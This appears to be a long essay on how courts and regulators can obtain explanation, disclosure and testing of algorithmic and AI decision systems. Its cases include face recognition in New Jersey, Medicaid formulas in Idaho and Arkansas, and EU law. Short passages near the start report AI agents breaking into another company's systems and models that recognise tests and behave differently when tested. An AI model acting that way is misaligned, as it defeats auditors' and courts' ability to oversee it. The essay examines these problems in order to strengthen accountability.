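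The classifiers were artificial, with five input features each, and the researchers knew the right answers when they trained the auditors, whereas a court's expert would not know them. The results still suggest that someone alleging unequal treatment should first ask for more queries, and that weights are more useful for detecting deception. They also give a reason to doubt an expert who claims to have judged a model's honesty from its internal state, unless the method has worked on similar cases.

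A defence expert in a DNA case can rent a working copy of STRmix, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside access to the most advanced AI systems is often limited to queries and depends on the developer's discretion. According to Goyal and colleagues, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

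Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone run and examine the models. A challenger would still need to know which version the company used and with what settings.

### Updates, random outputs and models that recognise a test

A company may replace its model before a rejected applicant has found a lawyer. If the new version has the same product name, the applicant could test it and wrongly conclude that the old one was sound. The company should therefore keep each version for as long as people can challenge the decisions made with it. Storing a copy costs little compared with training a model.

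STRmix's random search can change a likelihood ratio slightly, but a language model that chooses its words partly at random might refuse an application on one run and approve it on the next. If it refuses the same application 30% of the time, ten reruns have about a 3% chance of producing no refusals. The tester needs either the random starting point from the original run or enough reruns to estimate how often the model refuses. Applicants also have good reason to complain about a refusal that another run would probably have reversed.

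A system may also behave differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen's engineers programmed its diesel cars to reduce their emissions in laboratory conditions. A learned model can learn to recognise tests during training, without anyone programming it to. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test cases can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

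Goyal and colleagues simulated a company that answered a query with the model's response to a different input. When their auditor saw only verdicts, it could not distinguish honest answers from substitutes, however many queries it made. When it also saw the scores, it ranked the substitute as more suspicious than the honest answer 58% of the time on average. Adding access to every inner layer raised that to about 69%. Both rates are too low to prove that a company cheated on any single answer.

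Simpler precautions may work better. A tester could send queries through the channel that ordinary applicants use, so that neither the company nor the model can easily identify them as tests. The tester could also rerun old applications and compare the answers with the company's records from before the dispute.

### Face recognition in New Jersey

Face recognition software converts a photograph into a set of measurements, compares them with those in a database and lists the most similar faces. It usually does this even if the person photographed is not in the database. A hypothetical system that wrongly matches one in 100,000 pairs of strangers would produce about 100 false matches in a search of 10 million people.

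In November 2019, a man with a gun stole $8,950 from a shop in West New York, New Jersey. State analysts found no match for an image from the surveillance footage and offered to try again with a better one. Detectives instead sent the footage to the New York Police Department, where a detective chose a new still and returned Francisco Arteaga's photograph as a "possible match". Two employees then picked him out of sets of photographs, though one had not been there during the robbery.

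Arteaga's lawyer asked for 13 items. Prosecutors supplied two, which covered the matched photograph and the list of candidates with their scores. In *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, ordered them to produce the other 11. These included:

- the software's name, version, source code and error rates;
- the facial features it measured;
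- the original photograph and every edited copy;
- details of the database;
- the analyst's report and qualifications.

The prosecution planned to rely on the two witnesses at trial, not on the software. The court ordered disclosure anyway, because if the software had picked the wrong man, the witnesses would have had no photograph of the robber to choose. The software's other candidates might also have included the robber. The court treated the New York police as part of the prosecution team, so Arteaga did not have to subpoena them himself.

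The 13 items were better suited to DNA software than to a learned model. The court applied *Pickett*'s reasoning about source code to face recognition, but the list did not include the weights, a chance to run the search, or the training data, which Arteaga's own expert had called critical. Even with all 13 items, the expert could not have checked whether a different still from the same footage would have produced a different suspect.

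Arteaga never received the details. New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) reports that prosecutors said they could not supply them, largely because the search had taken place in another state. By then Arteaga had spent nearly four years in jail, and he pleaded guilty so he could go home to his children. The head of the public defender's forensic unit said prosecutors were giving other defendants the same answer.

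The state's Supreme Court narrowed the ruling on 24 June 2026. Police investigating a fatal shooting in Jersey City had searched with an Instagram photograph of a man known as "Fat Daddy", and the results included Tybear Miles. No witness identified him as the gunman. A trial judge ordered prosecutors to produce the same 13 items as in *Arteaga*. Fasciale (2026), who had also written *Pickett* as an appeals judge, rejected this automatic use of the list in *State v. Tybear Miles*.

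Writing for a unanimous court, Fasciale held that prosecutors had to identify the software, its version, its database and its operator. They also had to show how they had used it, including the original photograph, any edits and the matches. He expected most defendants to be entitled to this much. Defendants who want source code or other proprietary material must show a particular need for it, as in *Pickett*. Miles's lawyer had told the court that he did not know how helpful the code would be.

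This order of priorities makes sense for a learned model, because the version, the edits and the list of candidates are easy to produce and can expose a bad search. In one of the two searches, Miles ranked only eighth of ten. The court described the other search inconsistently, first saying that the top five results were all images of Miles and later that they were five other people. The difference matters greatly to a defence that somebody else did it, and the full records should show which description is correct.

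But *Miles* may not give defendants enough to test the model. A developer will probably claim that its weights and training data are proprietary, and the court did not discuss letting the defence run a search. The records may also not exist. The state police had no record of any request in the case, and the public defender's office said it was unclear where the search results had come from. Fasciale left the trial judge to choose a remedy if prosecutors fail to produce the required material. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that face recognition misidentifications had led to at least eight wrongful arrests nationally.

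### Proposed Rule 707

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 covers expert witnesses, but it does not clearly apply when a party presents a computer's conclusion without an expert. For example, a police officer might testify about a face recognition result without knowing how the software works. A committee of the federal judiciary proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap and published it for comment in August 2025. The draft applied Rule 702's tests to "machine-generated evidence" that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it, but exempted basic scientific instruments.

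The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. According to Williams's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026), the Justice Department thought that Rule 702 already covered such evidence and that the new rule addressed a speculative problem. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The Washington Legal Foundation warned in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that the rule would let in more unreliable testimony. Andrea Roth responded to the related fear that the rule would encourage people to do without experts, pointing out that "the status quo already allows this".

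Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out a revised version limited to artificial intelligence. The party offering the evidence would have to show that it:

1. will help the judge or jury;
2. is based on sufficient facts or data;
3. comes from reliable principles and methods;
4. reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

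That party would also have to give reasonable notice and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In "exceptional circumstances", a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

The draft note accompanying the rule is more useful to a challenger than the rule itself. Under the note, judges should consider whether the training data represented the relevant population, whether anyone had validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether its records would let someone reproduce the result. They should also consider whether the opposing party and independent evaluators have access to the system. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude that result unless an expert can show that the system's error rate is low.

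The rule would still leave large gaps. It would not have helped Arteaga or Miles even in a federal court, because neither prosecution planned to present the software's result at trial. An expert usually testifies about the results of DNA software, so Rule 702 would still govern them. And a judge who considers whether the other side had access to the software does not have to order that access.

In May 2026, the committee decided not to publish the revised version of Rule 707 and planned to consult technology experts in the autumn. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The rule had not taken effect by early December.

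### Inspection in the OpenAI copyright suits

Developers may object that opening a large model to opponents would expose trade secrets and users' private conversations. Courts have dealt with both concerns in copyright suits against OpenAI. In September 2024, authors suing the company in California agreed to terms that let their reviewers inspect its training data on a secured computer without internet access at OpenAI's San Francisco office. The reviewers had to sign a confidentiality agreement and leave their phones outside, and they could take notes but not copy the data into them.

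In a separate New York case, The New York Times and other newspapers searched OpenAI's training data. By November 2024, their lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours on the search. OpenAI engineers then erased the results stored on one of the machines. The company recovered most of the files but not their names or folders, and it blamed a settings change the newspapers had requested. The experts in *Ellis* also received files without folders, and in both cases the side under inspection controlled the computer.

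The newspapers also wanted to query the models. OpenAI proposed to provide $15,000 worth of queries before charging for more, while the Times expected to need about $800,000 worth at retail prices. A spending limit can defeat a test just as a limit on the number of queries can.

In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing details that could identify users. OpenAI objected that nearly all of them had nothing to do with the case, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

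These arrangements show that a court can give opponents controlled access to a large developer's data. They are weaker evidence that an ordinary person could use such access. The newspapers could pay for months of expert work, and they were mostly looking for copies of their own articles, which a text search can find. Finding out why a model refused somebody is harder. But a smaller inspection of one model and a few thousand past decisions would cost much less and expose far fewer people's data.

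### Proving which model the company used

A company can use a cryptographic commitment to record which model it is using without revealing the model. It combines the file of weights with a secret random number and runs them through a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint, then publishes the fingerprint or gives it to a regulator. Nobody can work out the weights from the fingerprint, but changing a single weight would produce a different fingerprint. If a dispute arises, the company gives the file and the random number to a court's expert, who recomputes the fingerprint and checks that it matches the original.

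A match shows that the company has produced the same file it committed to, but not that it used that file to judge a particular applicant. The company could show this with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Here the statement would be that a model with this fingerprint, given this application, produces a score of 62. The applicant could check the proof without seeing any of the model's weights. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposed combining commitments with zero-knowledge proofs to show that an organisation had applied the same rule to everyone.

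If Cybergenetics had made such a commitment to TrueAllele's code and supplied a matching proof for its output, it could have answered Matthews's doubt in *Ellis* about whether the working copy came from the code she was reading. Proofs for large models take a lot of computing, though. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported taking just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion weights. Proofs for the much smaller models that score application forms should take less computing.

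A proof that a company used a particular model does not show that the resulting decision was sound. The proof can be valid even if the model is biased, or if an accurate model received the wrong person's income. In *Arteaga*, a proof could have confirmed which software ran the search, but not whether the detective had chosen a misleading still. A company could also prove that its model gave a score of 62 and then let an employee override that score. If the model's output is partly random, the proof has to cover the random numbers too, or the company could rerun the model until it got the answer it wanted.

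A company that deposits a model's fingerprint only after a complaint could choose a better-behaved model, so it should deposit the fingerprint when it starts using the model. It should also include the cut-off score and any standing instructions, and attach the fingerprint to the record of every decision.

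## Access outside criminal trials: benefits, jobs, insurance and credit

A fingerprint attached to every decision helps a rejected applicant only if the law lets them demand that the company explain the decision, disclose evidence or let them test the system. Laws differ in which of these rights they grant, but debates about "transparency" often treat them as the same thing.

Suppose a bank's software refuses someone a loan. An explanation gives the main reasons, such as a low income, and might reveal that the bank had recorded the wrong salary. Disclosure provides documents and data, such as the formula, and could show that the formula leaves out income from a second job. Testing lets the applicant's expert run the software on other cases, and could show that it refuses women more often than men with the same finances. Federal law in the United States requires lenders to give specific reasons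 for refusing credit, so this applicant would get an explanation but not disclosure or testing.

### Idaho's disability budgets

The fullest access outside the criminal courts came in lawsuits about Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Idaho's programme pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home instead of in an institution. Around 2011, the state introduced a formula to set each person's yearly budget, and some budgets fell by as much as 42%, according to The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020).

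When Richard Eppink, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho, asked the state why, officials called the formula a trade secret, he told Stanley (2017) in *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case*. The ACLU sued in January 2012, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and within a couple of weeks the judge ordered the state to disclose the formula.

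The formula was simple. The *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho describes how it worked for one woman. It started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and adjusted for her other needs in the same way. But the state had derived the formula from past records with statistical software, so it was a small learned model, and its main faults were in the data.

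The state started with 3,512 records and threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Many of the others had identification numbers that matched nobody, or figures that were incomplete or unbelievable, including a budget of $24 million. The software could use only 733 records, or 21% of the original total. The court put the unused share at 66%, apparently because it did not count the 1,300 records discarded at the start.

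The state argued that the sample was still large enough. It might have been if the records were missing at random, but record-keeping problems had left the region around the city of Caldwell substantially underrepresented.

State officials estimated that the formula gave too little to 10% to 15% of participants, or about 360 to 540 of the roughly 3,600 people in the programme. They replied that the average participant spent less than their budget. The judge, Lynn Winmill, answered that "averages do not negate specifics". Abebe and colleagues give the same reason for testing DNA software on samples like the defendant's.

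The state had never checked how many budgets were too low. When staff still reconsidered individual budgets on request, they raised 62% of them. That was a strong reason to investigate, although the figure can't be applied to the whole programme because people with the worst budgets were probably the most likely to ask.

In March 2016, Winmill held that the formula was so unreliable that it violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedures when a government takes away something a person is entitled to. He ordered the state to produce plans to:

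- improve the formula and test it regularly;
- let participants see the parts of their assessment needed to challenge a cut, and use them on appeal;
- find each participant a competent person to help with an appeal;
- define "health and safety", the undefined standard that decided whether an appeal succeeded.

In a partial settlement, the state also agreed to let participants and the public inspect and copy its budget-setting methods, models and data. The plaintiffs' experts had already tested the formula, so the group received an explanation, disclosure and a test. A participant who appeals alone gets the documents and a helper, but no statistician to test the formula.

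Idaho has been slow to build a better system since the victory. *Litigating Algorithms 2019 US Report* (Richardson, Schultz and Southerland, 2019) describes a settlement under which participants were to receive the highest budget the old tool had given them until a new system was ready. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025), the state promised the new system by 2020 and missed a final deadline in 2022. It was still choosing an assessment tool in September 2025.

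### Arkansas's home-care hours

An Arkansas program pays for carers to visit disabled people at home. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed, but in 2016 the state switched to an algorithm designed by interRAI, an international group of health researchers. The best-known plaintiff was Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) reports that his hours fell from 56 a week to 32, although his condition had not changed.

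The algorithm used about 60 answers from a long questionnaire to sort people into categories, each with a set number of hours of care. Lecher (2018) reports in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* that, for some people, scoring three instead of four on a single item could mean losing dozens of hours a month. Nurses who were asked about the cuts blamed the computer.

Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of Ledgerwood and an elderly woman, Ethel Jacobs. In court, he asked Brant Fries, interRAI's president, to work out Jacobs's category himself from her answers. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation, and the state restored Jacobs's hours.

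The case revealed that the software company had installed a version of the algorithm that ignored diabetes. Fries later estimated that this had disadvantaged about 19% of all beneficiaries. The company had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people, in most cases lowering their hours.

The company accepted that the cerebral palsy problem was its error. Fries denied that the diabetes omission was an error, because New York used the same version, though he thought the other version suited Arkansas slightly better. Even if he was right, Arkansas had not known it was using that version.

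AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018) says that the errors came to light only after careful examination of the code and its documentation. Lecher's account suggests that recalculating one person's result first exposed the wrong version. The test required the algorithm's designer to answer questions with a real case in front of him, but it did not require a laboratory or thousands of queries.

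Ordinary appeals had not exposed these problems. De Liban told Lecher that at one point before the ruling, only 9 of the 196 people who appealed had won, mostly on procedural grounds. Some of the others may have had correct results, but they had no way to find out.

The courts' rulings did not rest on the errors. In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (November 2016), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas found that the state had not given Jacobs adequate notice, but rejected her claim that it lacked clear standards. The state then began sending people lists of the answers that had changed since their last assessment. These lists were a better explanation, but they could not have revealed that the software ignored diabetes.

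Ledgerwood and six other beneficiaries won a separate case in state court in May 2018 because officials had not properly notified the public about the new method. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* says the judge barred the department from using the method for anyone until it adopted the rule correctly. The department brought the method back under an emergency rule. The trial judge held the department in contempt, but the state Supreme Court reversed that decision 5 to 2, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

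The state replaced the algorithm in 2019. Richardson and colleagues report that the new assessment found about 30% of people on the program ineligible, although the eligibility criteria had not changed. If a court objects only to how a state announced a formula, the state can still introduce another bad one.

### Houston's teachers and a sentence in Wisconsin

Houston's school district used a private company's software to score teachers by their students' test results. It first used the scores to award bonuses and later to penalise teachers. When members of the teachers' union asked to examine the system, the district told them it was the company's private property.

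After the union sued, the company let the union's expert examine the system under what the AI Now Institute calls "extreme constraints". The expert could not work out how the system produced the scores. This failure helped the Houston union argue that teachers could not check their scores, since even an expert had been unable to. In the disputes over STRmix, by contrast, people cited restricted reviews as evidence that the software was sound.

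In 2017, a federal judge allowed that claim to go to trial. He suggested that the proper remedy for a secret formula might be to stop using it for such decisions, which would keep the trade secret intact. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that nobody could independently verify. This remedy is useful when a vendor cannot be made to disclose its software, as in *Deeds*, because it puts pressure on the customer instead.

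The Wisconsin Supreme Court was less demanding in *State v. Loomis* (2016), a sentencing case. The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis had seen a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending and whose developer kept its method secret. The court held that Loomis had enough opportunity to challenge the score because he could check his questionnaire answers and the public records behind it. It allowed judges to use such scores if they received written warnings about the scores' limits and did not rely on the scores alone.

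Checking the answers can reveal that a criminal record is wrong, but not that the tool gives a correct record too much weight. A judge who doesn't know how the tool weighs its inputs also cannot tell how much to discount the score, so the warnings were a poor substitute for access.

### Job applications and insurance claims

Due process binds governments, so people rejected by private companies need another legal claim before they can ask a court for evidence. Derek Mobley, who is Black, is over 40 and has a disability, says that Workday's screening software helped employers reject him for more than 100 jobs. Workday denies that its software makes hiring decisions.

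In May 2025, a federal judge in California allowed Mobley's age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its software in the relevant period. In July 2025, the judge ordered the company to identify customers that had enabled certain AI features. To find out whether the software disadvantages older applicants, Mobley's experts would also need scores and outcomes for a large number of them, or the chance to submit test applications.

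Families of patients in private Medicare plans have sued the insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of their claims but let the contract claims continue. The families can therefore seek evidence of whether the company let software make decisions that its policies promised medical staff would make. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

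The lawsuit alleges that nH Predict has an error rate of 90%. *The AIgorithm That Said No*, from the American Council on Science and Health, explains that this figure is the share of appealed denials that UnitedHealth or a judge reversed. If patients appeal 10 of 1,000 denials and win 9, the reversal rate is 90%, but nobody has checked the other 990. A random sample of denials, reviewed by doctors who had not seen the software's estimates, would be a much better test.

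### What European law gives

The European Union's data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit check had rated her a poor risk.

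The court held that Dun & Bradstreet, the company that assessed her, had to explain in an understandable way which of her data it had used and how. The company might meet this duty by telling her how far different data would have changed the result, for example that a higher income would have led to approval. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough.

The judges also rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied people access if it would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. This protects secrets better than publication would, but the person depends on an official to notice a fault.

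Drivers for Uber and Ola had won similar rights from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. The court found that human involvement in some of these decisions was little more than symbolic, so Uber had to explain them. Ola had to explain, among other things, the fraud scores it gave drivers. The court was not persuaded that trade secrets justified withholding this information. It did not give drivers for either company a chance to test the software.

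Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when the decision significantly affects a person and the AI use is high-risk, which includes many uses in employment, credit, insurance and public benefits. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules that define these high-risk systems until as late as December 2027. Without those rules, an applicant would find it harder to show that Article 86 covered their case.

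The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, goes further on evidence. An injured person who presents a plausible claim can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court must presume the product was defective, though the manufacturer can try to prove otherwise. The directive covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

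A court may also presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that one is likely. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so these rules would help a patient injured by a faulty insulin-dosing app. Someone who had only lost a job or a loan could not use them, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination alone.

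| Law or case | Explanation | Disclosure | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Reasons for each cut | Formula, data and assessment records | By the plaintiffs' experts |
| Arkansas | List of changed answers | During the lawsuit | One case recalculated in court |
| Houston | Little beyond the score | Refused at first, then limited | Restricted expert review |
| *Loomis* | Score and general warnings | Answers, but not their weights | None |
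| EU data protection law | How the person's data led to the result | The person's own data; a court or regulator sees disputed secrets | None |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the decision's main elements | None | None |
| Product Liability Directive | None | Relevant evidence, if the claim is plausible | No express right |

European law gives explanations to far more people than the American lawsuits have, but an explanation can easily fail to reveal faults like those in Idaho and Arkansas. A credit company that built its model from records as poor as Idaho's could still truthfully tell an applicant that a higher income would have changed the result.

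### When the stakes are small

Testing every refusal of a €10 phone contract would cost far more than the contracts are worth. Eppink estimated that testing Idaho's formula cost about $50,000. The court awarded the plaintiffs another $400,234 in legal fees for the first four years of work.

Idaho used one formula for everybody. In a class of about 4,000 people, testing it cost $12.50 per person and legal fees came to about $100 per person, while a single person could lose $20,000 of care in a year. If 100,000 customers faced the same credit model, a $50,000 test would cost 50 cents per customer. The number of people a system is used on is therefore a better guide to whether a test is worth paying for than the amount at stake in one decision.

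Even a successful individual case can cost more than most people could risk over their own care hours. In Jacobs's federal case, the judge ordered Arkansas to pay $8,007 for depositions and half of the $151,560 that Legal Aid requested in fees, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*.

It makes sense to give everyone an explanation, since a company can automate most of the work, and to give relevant records to anyone who appeals. Full testing could apply only to systems that judge many people or make very serious decisions about a few. A company should not be able to avoid testing by arguing that each person has lost only a little.

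### Gaming the system

People who know how a system scores them may change their answers to get a better result. In Idaho, assessors used a copyrighted questionnaire about everyday abilities, and its publisher warned that disclosure would encourage "teaching to the test". The state let participants look at particular questions but not copy them, and its hearing officers refused to let them use the booklet on appeal.

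Winmill found this unfair because a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars, and assessors added up the scores by hand. He thought a protective order could deal with most of the publisher's concern, especially if participants saw only the scoring pages they needed.

The dispute arose again when Idaho planned to switch to a different assessment. Its owner, a professional association, refused to let participants see the user's manual "under any circumstances" and gave notice that it would not renew its contract. Magistrate Judge Candy Dale wrote in her *Memorandum Decision and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2023) that the assessment would remain a "black box" without the manual. She refused to let the state withhold it in every case.

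The plaintiffs had asked for the manual only after an assessment had led to a cut, so nobody could use it to prepare for that assessment. Someone could still use it to prepare for a later one, because Idaho reassesses people every year. But the association already sold the manual on its website without requiring buyers to prove their qualifications, so keeping it secret protected very little. Dale also suggested giving participants independent assessors who had the manual and could testify for them, which would let someone challenge a score without learning how to manipulate the next one.

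The risk of gaming is a stronger objection to disclosure when a system looks for fraud, because a driver who knows which pattern of trips triggers an alert can avoid it. It is a weak objection to disclosing how a system uses facts that people cannot easily fake, such as how much weight a lender gives to age. In either case, an expert can test the system under a protective order without telling the client where the thresholds are.

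### Other people's records

A challenger often needs data about other people. Nobody could have discovered from a single participant's file that Idaho's formula underrepresented one region, but the other files contained details of people's disabilities and care. The settlement therefore allowed the state to remove identifying information before disclosing data. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas recorded that the parties in the Arkansas case agreed to a protective order that also covered private information.

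Removing names works well for checking a formula, because the check uses people's ages, needs and budgets but not their identities. It works less well for people with rare conditions in small towns, because a neighbour might recognise them from those details. In such cases, an expert could examine the full records on a secured computer and report only totals. Privacy is a good reason to limit access to the records, but not to restrict it to the organisation that made the decisions.

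### Individuals, groups and regulators

An individual claim can correct one person's result while the system stays in use. Richardson and colleagues describe a juvenile case in Washington, DC, in which the defence showed that one of only two validation studies behind a violence-risk tool was an unpublished master's thesis. The judge refused to use the tool for that defendant, but other judges in the same court kept using it.

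People who sue as a group can share the cost and show a pattern, and their success can make the next challenge easier. When Oregon cut disabled people's hours in 2017, a lawsuit revealed that the state had programmed a 30% reduction into its assessment tool. Faced with the Idaho ruling and with no legal justification for the cut, Oregon quickly agreed to restore everyone's hours. But a group claim takes years if the government resists. Eppink (2023) told the US Senate that the Idaho plaintiffs were still fighting "black box secrecy" more than seven years after winning.

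People can sometimes avoid a long lawsuit by using public records laws. In late 2020, Arkansas stopped paying unemployment benefits to thousands of people after an identity-checking algorithm flagged their claims as suspicious. *Unemployment Benefits ID Checks* describes how Legal Aid requested records about the algorithm and the state's Supreme Court ordered their release. Such laws cover government records, though, so they would not have helped Mobley get evidence from a private employer.

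Regulators can inspect a system before it harms anyone, without waiting for a victim to hire a lawyer. They can also review every decision, not only those that people contest. Brown and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment system, which made about 48,000 fraud accusations. A state review later found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong. The law professor Jennifer Oliva would require safety checks before insurers use software to approve or deny care, according to The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care*.

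But regulators can miss problems or even encourage them. The federal agency that oversees Medicaid approved Arkansas's new programme on the understanding that the state would use an "objective tool" to allocate hours. Its approval did not prevent the coding error, which only a lawsuit exposed. De Liban also found that the state had never projected the size of the cuts, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). A regulator could have asked for that projection before approving the change.

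Regulators are therefore best placed to demand tests before a system goes into use, while the people it affects are more likely to notice when it treats a particular condition badly. What those people find can help in other states, because states often buy similar tools. In May 2026, Nicholas Bessey, a disabled Nebraskan, sued over Nebraska's use of assessments from interRAI, whose algorithm had caused the dispute in Arkansas. Legal Aid of Nebraska's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State* (2026) reports that he wants the court to bar the state from using its current process until that process meets legal requirements. His lawyers can start by asking which version of the algorithm Nebraska installed and whether it takes diabetes into account.
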